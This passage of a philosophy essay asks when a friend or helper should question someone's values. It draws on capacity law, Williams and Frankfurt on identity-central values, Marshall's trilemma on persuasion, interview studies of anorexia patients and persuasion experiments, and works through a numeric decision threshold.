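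Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, replies that Douglas considers only one of the two errors an assessor can make. If an assessor wrongly judges that a patient who refuses surgery lacks capacity, doctors may operate on him against a decision he was able to make. That wrong is also worse when more is at stake, as when doctors override a woman who refuses an intervention in childbirth. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

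Pugh would keep the threshold fixed and gather better evidence for riskier decisions. He adapts an example from the code of practice for England's capacity law. Elliot agrees to live in a care home, then breaks his leg and tells hospital staff that he doesn't want to go back. The nurses think he may be depressed and confused. A specialist might find that he isn't depressed, or his daughter might say that his new wish contradicts everything he has told her. The extra evidence could correct a mistaken judgment that he has capacity or that he lacks it. Pugh doesn't recommend gathering this much evidence for every decision, because it takes time and money, and patients may find the scrutiny distressing or begin to doubt themselves.

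Wilks argued that a less careful test is a lower standard, just as an easier exam is. Pugh answers that passing an easy exam doesn't mean a student has learned the material. He seems right, and the difference matters because better evidence, unlike a change in the threshold, can show that an assessor was mistaken about someone.

Shipsides and colleagues distinguish three things that might increase with risk: the ability a patient must have, the evidence an assessor must have, and the effort that goes into the assessment. They argue that under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the law in England and Wales, higher risk doesn't raise the ability or the standard of evidence required, but assessors may put more effort into risky cases.

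### What carries over to a question

A doctor who finds that a patient lacks capacity takes a decision away from him. Liam still decides for himself after his friend asks whether he is happy, and if she is wrong, he can tell her so and get married. Pugh's objection to Douglas therefore has much less force against her, and she can lower the bar for asking as the danger to Liam grows. The objection regains its force as she moves from asking to acting, for instance if she considers hiding his passport before the honeymoon.

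Douglas's comparison of the two errors applies here almost unchanged, because the formula for the bar has the same structure. It compares the harm of leaving a faulty value alone with the harm of disturbing a sound one.

Wicclair's objection also applies to friends. Liam's friend would ask him searching questions about getting married but probably none about calling it off. That is fine if she asks only because one choice looks more dangerous to her. But she can't judge whether he is thinking clearly by whether he agrees with her. The same goes for Hannah's doctor if he questions 24-year-old patients who want to be sterilized but not those who want a baby.

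Pickering and colleagues also make a useful point about risk. Suppose Marta climbs mountains without a rope. Because she could die, a friend may raise the subject on fairly slight evidence that climbing no longer suits her. The danger threatens everything else Marta values, so the friend can ask whether she has thought about it, but it isn't itself evidence that climbing no longer suits her. If Marta has considered the danger carefully for years and still loves climbing, her friend can't keep treating it as proof that she is confused.

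Saks's question about who defines harm matters even more outside hospitals, where friends have no guidelines to follow. A helper should estimate, as far as she can, what a person stands to gain or lose by that person's own values. For Jack, the Jehovah's Witness, accepting blood could mean losing the afterlife. A friend who counted that as no loss because she doesn't share his faith would be judging his life by her values.

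Pugh's advice to look for better evidence suits friends well, because they can often get it easily. Tom's sister could visit the monastery, or talk to someone who has left it, before she decides what to write. She should keep her inquiries modest, since Tom could reasonably feel hurt if he learned she had been interviewing his friends about him. She also shouldn't ask him in every letter whether he is sure, because that could wear down his confidence in a decision that may be good. But when the danger is immediate, a helper can't wait for better evidence. Someone who sees bruises on a friend should ask about them right away, and find out more before urging the friend to do anything.

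## Values central to a person's identity

After three years in the monastery, Tom probably thinks of himself as a monk. If his sister writes to ask whether he is happy there, he may hear a doubt about the monastery and therefore about him. That seems a reason for her to be more careful. But if the group is a cult, building his whole idea of himself around it puts him in more danger.

### What makes a value central

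Centrality is how much a value is part of a person's sense of who she is. Central values are usually important ones, but a value can be one without being the other. Almost everyone cares a lot about health, yet few people would mention it if asked who they are. A man who left Wales at twenty may speak Welsh only twice a year and still feel that he would be a different person without it.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described one way a value can be central to a person's identity. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he wrote about ground projects, which are closely tied to a person's existence and do much to give their life meaning. These projects involve what he elsewhere called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. A woman's desire to see her daughter grow up is categorical, whereas she wants a warm coat for next winter only on the assumption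 that she will be alive to wear it. People usually have several connected projects, and Williams thought that life would lose its meaning only if they lost all or most of them.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt was interested in what people can't bring themselves to do. One of his examples is a mother who decides, after careful thought, that giving up her child for adoption would be best. When the moment comes, she finds she can't. She hasn't changed her mind about what is best, and nobody is stopping her. She also differs from an addict who hates his craving, because she doesn't want to be rid of the love that holds her back. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity, and he thought such limits make up a large part of who a person is.

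Williams's account suggests asking what Tom would have left if he lost the monastery, and Frankfurt's suggests asking whether he could leave even if he decided to. On either account, a value can be central without being good. For example, a man's ground project may be a feud with his brother, and a woman may be unable to stop loving someone who hits her.

### The case for a higher bar

Questioning a value central to someone's identity is likely to hurt more than questioning a minor choice, even if the person is sure the questioner is wrong. If a friend tells a nurse that she should have gone into another profession, she may take it to mean that she has wasted thirty years and that the friend never thought much of her. She would soon forget a similar remark about her choice of car.

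The nurse has also had thirty years of bad shifts to reconsider. She has probably thought of her friend's objection before and either answered it or learned to live with it. This is a good reason for the friend to doubt herself, but long experience doesn't always include much reflection, and some people arrange their lives around a value partly to avoid examining it.

Williams's point about reasons to go on is the most serious. A farmer who comes to think that farming was a mistake may lose his daily routine, his standing among his neighbors and his hopes for his children all at once. Most people have other projects to fall back on, and a helper should find out whether this person does. She should also be willing to stay around after raising such a serious doubt. If she isn't, she should leave it to somebody else.

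### Marshall's trilemma

Marshall's philosophy paper *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* gives another reason for caution. He argues that trying to change certain beliefs is disrespectful unless something about the situation defeats that presumption. He favors persuasion and thinks it is sometimes obligatory, but he also thinks that even well-meaning persuaders often have something to apologize for.

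Marshall's argument covers beliefs with two features. First, the person maintains the belief largely for personal reasons, such as keeping her place in a community or thinking well of herself, rather than because of the evidence. Second, she or the people around her take the belief to show that she is good at weighing evidence. Marshall suggests measuring this by how much an insult hurts. He would mind hearing "you don't know what you're talking about" more in a conversation about Kant, whom he studies, than in one about baking.

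Suppose that Ray doubts climate change, as do nearly all his friends, and his niece wants to change his mind. She has three options:

- She can show him temperature records and ignore what the belief does for him. Marshall calls this insensitive, because she is interfering with Ray's perfectly acceptable aim of keeping his friends without giving it any thought.
- She can tell him that he believes it only because his friends do. This is uncivil, because it attacks his standing as someone who thinks for himself.
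- She can tell him about farmers who changed their minds and stayed popular, having chosen the stories to calm a fear she never mentions. This is manipulative, because she is working on his psychology in secret when she should be reasoning with him.

Marshall's real example of the third option is a method of political canvassing that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman have tested. Canvassers spend about ten minutes with a voter, listen without judging, and exchange stories about experiences such as being treated as different. They aim to reduce the voter's hostility towards transgender people or undocumented immigrants. Marshall thinks the method's benefits may well justify it. But the canvassers seem open-minded when they aren't, and they don't tell voters about their training.

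### From beliefs to values

The charge of insensitivity applies to values in much the same way. Tiberius gives the example of Joe, a gay evangelical Christian. A friend who urges Joe to leave his church without considering that everyone he loves is in it is as careless as Ray's niece with her temperature records.

Incivility is less of a problem with values than with beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to be based on evidence, so telling Ray that he holds his belief for the companionship points out a defect in it. But companionship is a good reason to value a church. Joe's friend can say, "I know most of the people you love are there," without accusing him of anything. She would insult him only if she implied that he had no better reason to stay, or that his talk of God was a cover for wanting companionship. Marshall says that a belief can escape the trilemma if it has little to do with the person's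 standing as a thinker, and he mentions certain private religious convictions. So a helper who questions a value can often take the second option and talk openly about what the value does for the person, which leaves her no need to manipulate him.

The trilemma also depends on the speaker trying to change someone's mind. Marshall sees nothing manipulative in a conversation without that aim. The blues musician Daryl Davis approached Roger Kelly, a Ku Klux Klan leader, simply because he wanted to understand Kelly's racist views. They talked for years, and Kelly eventually left the Klan. A friend who really wants to know how Joe lives with the conflict can talk to him in the same spirit. If she has already decided that he should leave, phrasing her opinion as a question doesn't avoid the trilemma, because she is only pretending to be curious.

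Marshall distinguishes circumstances that remove the disrespect from those that only outweigh it, in which case the persuader may still owe an apology. Fully informed consent can remove the disrespect, but people seldom know what they are agreeing to. Marshall imagines a man who thinks the moon landings were a hoax and sits behind a sign inviting passers-by to change his mind. If a skilled debater took apart the man's whole view of the world and ignored signs that he was breaking down, the debater would be insensitive despite the invitation.

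Joe might likewise ask, "Do you think I should leave?" and expect an opinion about one congregation. He hasn't agreed to an argument about whether God exists, so his friend can stop now and then to ask whether he wants to go on. Like Tsai, Marshall thinks that closeness and a history of helping each other can keep such a conversation from offending.

### What a rule of silence would protect

Helpers have reason to question even central values, because a faulty value does the most damage when a person has arranged much of her life around it. If the watch collector is making a mistake, he loses some money and some evenings, but Tom could lose far more if his monastery is a cult. Tom is also less likely to discover the mistake by himself, since he judges everything else by the standards he learned there.

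A rule against questioning central values would stop helpers from questioning the worst errors, and it would benefit the people who cause them. For example, a controlling husband who drives away his wife's friends makes the marriage a larger part of her identity. Under such a rule, each friend he drove away would give the remaining friends more reason to say nothing.

These are strong objections to a fixed rule, but most central values aren't faulty, so a helper may still need better grounds than usual to question one.

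### Joe's two identities

Joe's case is hard partly because his religious and sexual identities are both central to him. A rule against questioning central values would cover both and leave the conflict between them unresolved. Even if his friend said nothing, his pastor would presumably still question his sexual identity when preaching about sexuality.

Tiberius admits that, given what she thinks of such religions, she would be inclined to talk Joe into joining a different church. She then notes that he may not care much about romantic relationships, a possibility many friends would overlook. If so, he might be able to stay in his church, remain single and fulfill almost everything he values. But if he badly wants a partner, he could lose decades to the conflict.

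Tiberius's condition that the person be able to change gives some guidance. In 2009 an American Psychological Association task force concluded that efforts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to succeed and involved some risk of harm. Pressing Joe to change his attractions would not help him. He could change churches, as some people do, but that doesn't show that he should.

Both sides of the argument about central values apply to him. He has lived with the conflict since he was a teenager, and a friend from outside his church is unlikely to have an argument he hasn't heard. If he left the church, he might lose his friends, his Sundays and his hope of heaven all at once, which is close to losing what Williams thought a person couldn't do without. But if his friend says nothing, he may have nobody to talk to who isn't on the church's side.

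She could begin by asking whether he hopes to share his life with someone. If he says he prays about it every night, he has named the conflict himself, and she can ask how he thinks it might end. If he says he gave up thinking about it years ago, he may be content or resigned, and she will need more than one conversation to find out which.

### Patients who see anorexia as part of themselves

A person with severe anorexia can die if nobody questions a value central to their identity. For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (2006), Tan, Hope and colleagues interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents, and drew attention to changes in what the patients valued. Such patients may feel that the disorder is part of their identity and come to value thinness more than life, according to a summary of this research in *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia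 Nervosa*.

Not all patients describe it this way, however. The same research group later interviewed 29 young women. The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011) reports that almost all of them brought up a "real" or authentic self and its relationship to anorexia, although the interviewers never asked about identity. Many saw the illness as separate from that self, and some described a struggle between the two.

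*Externalizing your eating disorder* (Voswinkel, Rijkers and colleagues, 2021) found a similar range of views among 14 patients in the Netherlands. One called the illness something from outside, while another said, "Without it I don't exist." Others thought of it as a second side of themselves. A patient's view could also change over time. When a patient says "This is who I am," a helper should therefore believe that she feels it, but shouldn't assume that she will still feel it in a year.

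The Dutch interviews also show how it feels to have such a value questioned. They concerned "externalizing", in which clinicians and relatives talk about the illness as separate from the patient. A nurse might ask whether a girl is refusing the cheese because she dislikes it or because of her eating disorder. This is meant to spare the patient, but almost half of the patients interviewed felt personally attacked by it. All of those patients felt that anorexia had absorbed them or become tangled up with who they were. About half of the sample had sometimes felt wrongly accused, because others blamed the illness for what the patients really thought or wanted. Many also said that such a comment at first made the illness take over, though later they could often see that the comment might have been right.

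Yet most of the patients found the approach helpful as well as difficult, and some thought they needed it to recover. Fourteen patients from one center can't show how common any of this is. But their accounts suggest that the hurt is real, and that it doesn't by itself determine whether a helper should speak. They also suggest that a helper should speak about particular things, since a father who attributes every disagreement to anorexia gives his daughter good reason to stop listening to him.

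*Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) reports that everyone in the 29 interviews thought it right to override a patient's refusal of treatment to save her life. Many were later grateful for treatment they had resisted. Fifteen of the women had lost some freedom to choose in their own treatment, though only two had been under a formal legal order. Most thought compulsion did little good when life wasn't in danger, because a patient has to cooperate to recover. How they got on with their parents and the staff mattered more to them than whether they had had a choice.

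Gratitude after treatment is weaker evidence than it looks, because treatment may have given these women new values, just as having a child would give Hannah new ones. Of the 29 women, 26 were still in treatment of some kind. Objections from patients who still value anorexia would be more convincing, and many such patients do object to it. *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* reports interviews with eight patients. All eight described anorexia as an expression of their principles, but seven also described it as sabotaging their values. One of them, Laura, was annoyed that she couldn't even pursue her great passion, because "I let food and thinness get in the way." A helper who reminds Laura of that passion is making an internal criticism that Laura has already made herself.

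*The ability to value* adds that someone may prize being thin and also not want to die. It warns clinicians against judging a patient incapable of deciding merely because they think her values are wrong. A patient's view of treatment can also change quickly. *Perspectives on Involuntary Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* cites a study of patients who denied that they needed to be in hospital. After two weeks there, 41 percent had changed their minds.

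### Experiments on threatened beliefs

Experiments confirm that people hold on to beliefs they identify with. In *Neural Correlates of Maintaining One's Political Beliefs in the Face of Counterevidence* (2016), Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris gave 40 strongly liberal Americans counterarguments to eight political and eight non-political statements they had agreed with. The participants changed their minds much less about the political statements. This may be because they knew more about politics and could spot the exaggerations in some of the counterarguments. But Marshall cites a large replication of other work, in which Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found that social identity has a robust effect on how people judge evidence.

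Thinking of an attitude as moral also makes it harder to change. In *Making It Moral* (2016), Luttrell, Petty and colleagues led some people to believe that their existing attitudes had a moral basis. In two experiments, a persuasive message then changed these people's attitudes less than it changed other people's. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes with Moral Messages* (2019), Luttrell and colleagues found that people with morally based attitudes responded better to moral counterarguments than to practical ones. Joe might therefore listen to a friend who talked about mercy in scripture, but not to one who told him he would have more fun elsewhere.

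Challenging someone rarely seems to entrench their view, at least on factual claims, though helpers sometimes fear that it will. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) corrected people's beliefs on 52 politically charged issues in experiments with more than 10,000 participants. They found almost no sign that corrections made anyone more convinced of the original error.

Psychologists have tried to make challenges less threatening through self-affirmation. Before reading an unwelcome message, people write for a few minutes about something else they value, such as their friendships. The theory is that someone who feels secure about herself overall has less need to defend one belief. Epton, Harris and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments with health messages. Affirmation made people slightly more willing to accept the message (0.17 standard deviations) and had a larger effect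 on behavior (0.32). If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.17 means about 57 of every 100 affirmed people were more accepting than the average person who hadn't done the exercise.

The method has worked less well with political identity. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), by Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, brought together studies by several independent teams, which consistently found little effect. So Joe's friend shouldn't expect much from praising his kindness before she mentions the church. Praising him only to lower his defenses would also be what Marshall calls manipulation.

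Listening seems to help a little. Kalla and Broockman (2020) reported three field experiments on canvassing with 6,869 voters. In one of them, arguments alone had no detectable effect on attitudes towards undocumented immigrants. Similar conversations that included a non-judgmental exchange of stories shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 of a standard deviation, though the effect lasted at least four months. A friend has more influence than a stranger canvassing about policy, but Joe also has far more invested in his church than most voters have in immigration policy.

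### Reworking the bar

The formula from the discussion of stakes can show how much centrality matters. With the invented numbers in that discussion, the bar for an ordinary value was 0.28. For a central value, only two of those numbers need to change at first, the cost of asking (C = 2) and the chance of fixing a faulty value (r = 0.2).

If a central value makes the question hurt four times as much, C is 8 and the bar rises to 13/25, or 0.52. If the value is also half as likely to change, r falls to 0.1 and the bar rises to 13/15, or 0.87, so the friend would have to be very confident before she spoke.

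This calculation leaves out the opposite argument, that a faulty central value does more damage. The table adds it.

| | C | r | Gain from mending (B) | Loss from dislodging (D) | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value | 2 | 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 0.28 |
| The question hurts more | 8 | 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 0.52 |
| The value is also harder to change | 8 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0.87 |
| More to lose either way | 8 | 0.1 | 300 | 300 | 0.51 |
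| Severe anorexia | 8 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.12 |

When both B and D rise to 300, the bar falls to 0.51, which is still well above the bar for an ordinary value. Raising the stakes further can't lower it to that level. With r at 0.1 and q (the chance of dislodging a sound value) still at 0.05, the bar stays above one third however much is at stake, as long as the person could lose as much by giving up a sound value as by keeping a faulty one. This is probably true of Joe, who could lose most of what he loves through either mistake.

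Severe anorexia is different because the possible losses are unequal. A patient who keeps the value may die, while one who gives it up loses something that was already interfering with her other values. A helper can therefore raise the subject on fairly slight evidence, even though the value is central and the question will hurt.

A value that resists change should arguably also be hard to dislodge when it is sound, so q should fall along with r. Also halving q in the third row lowers the bar only from 0.87 to 0.84, because most of the bar comes from the hurt of being asked.

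### Questioning only the specification

A helper can avoid some of this harm by questioning how a person pursues a central value rather than the value itself, as Jane's friend does when she suggests another art. Joe's friend could ask whether his faith has to be lived out in this particular congregation. Suppose the harm from this question is 3, its chance of working is one in five, and what is at stake is worth 60 either way. The bar is then 6/15, or 0.40. Joe has less to gain from such a question than from a change in his deepest beliefs, but the question hurts him less and is more likely to do some good.

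The compromise works only if the person sees the value the same way the helper does. A friend with no religion may see little difference between churches, but if Joe believes that only his church teaches the truth about salvation, asking him to change churches means asking him to give up the core value. She should find out whether he believes this before she recommends another church.

Sometimes the core value itself is the problem. If Tom has come to believe that he must obey his leader in everything, moving to another house run by the same leader won't help him. A patient who sees starving herself as self-discipline might take up running to prove her discipline, and harm herself that way instead. Her therapist may have to ask why she needs to prove it so much.

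Marshall recommends a similar compromise, which he calls "aiming lower", in which the helper tries to change a related belief that matters less to the person. But he adds that deliberately avoiding the real disagreement can coddle or manipulate someone. Joe's friend may say "I'm not asking you to give up your faith" only if it is true. If she privately hopes that a more liberal church will be his first step towards giving up religion, she is misleading him about what she wants, and he might well have refused to discuss it had he known.

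As long as she is honest about this, she could ask whether he has ever visited a church that shares most of his beliefs and accepts gay members. He may never have heard of one, or he may tell her that he went to one for six months and everybody was kind, but he couldn't pray there.
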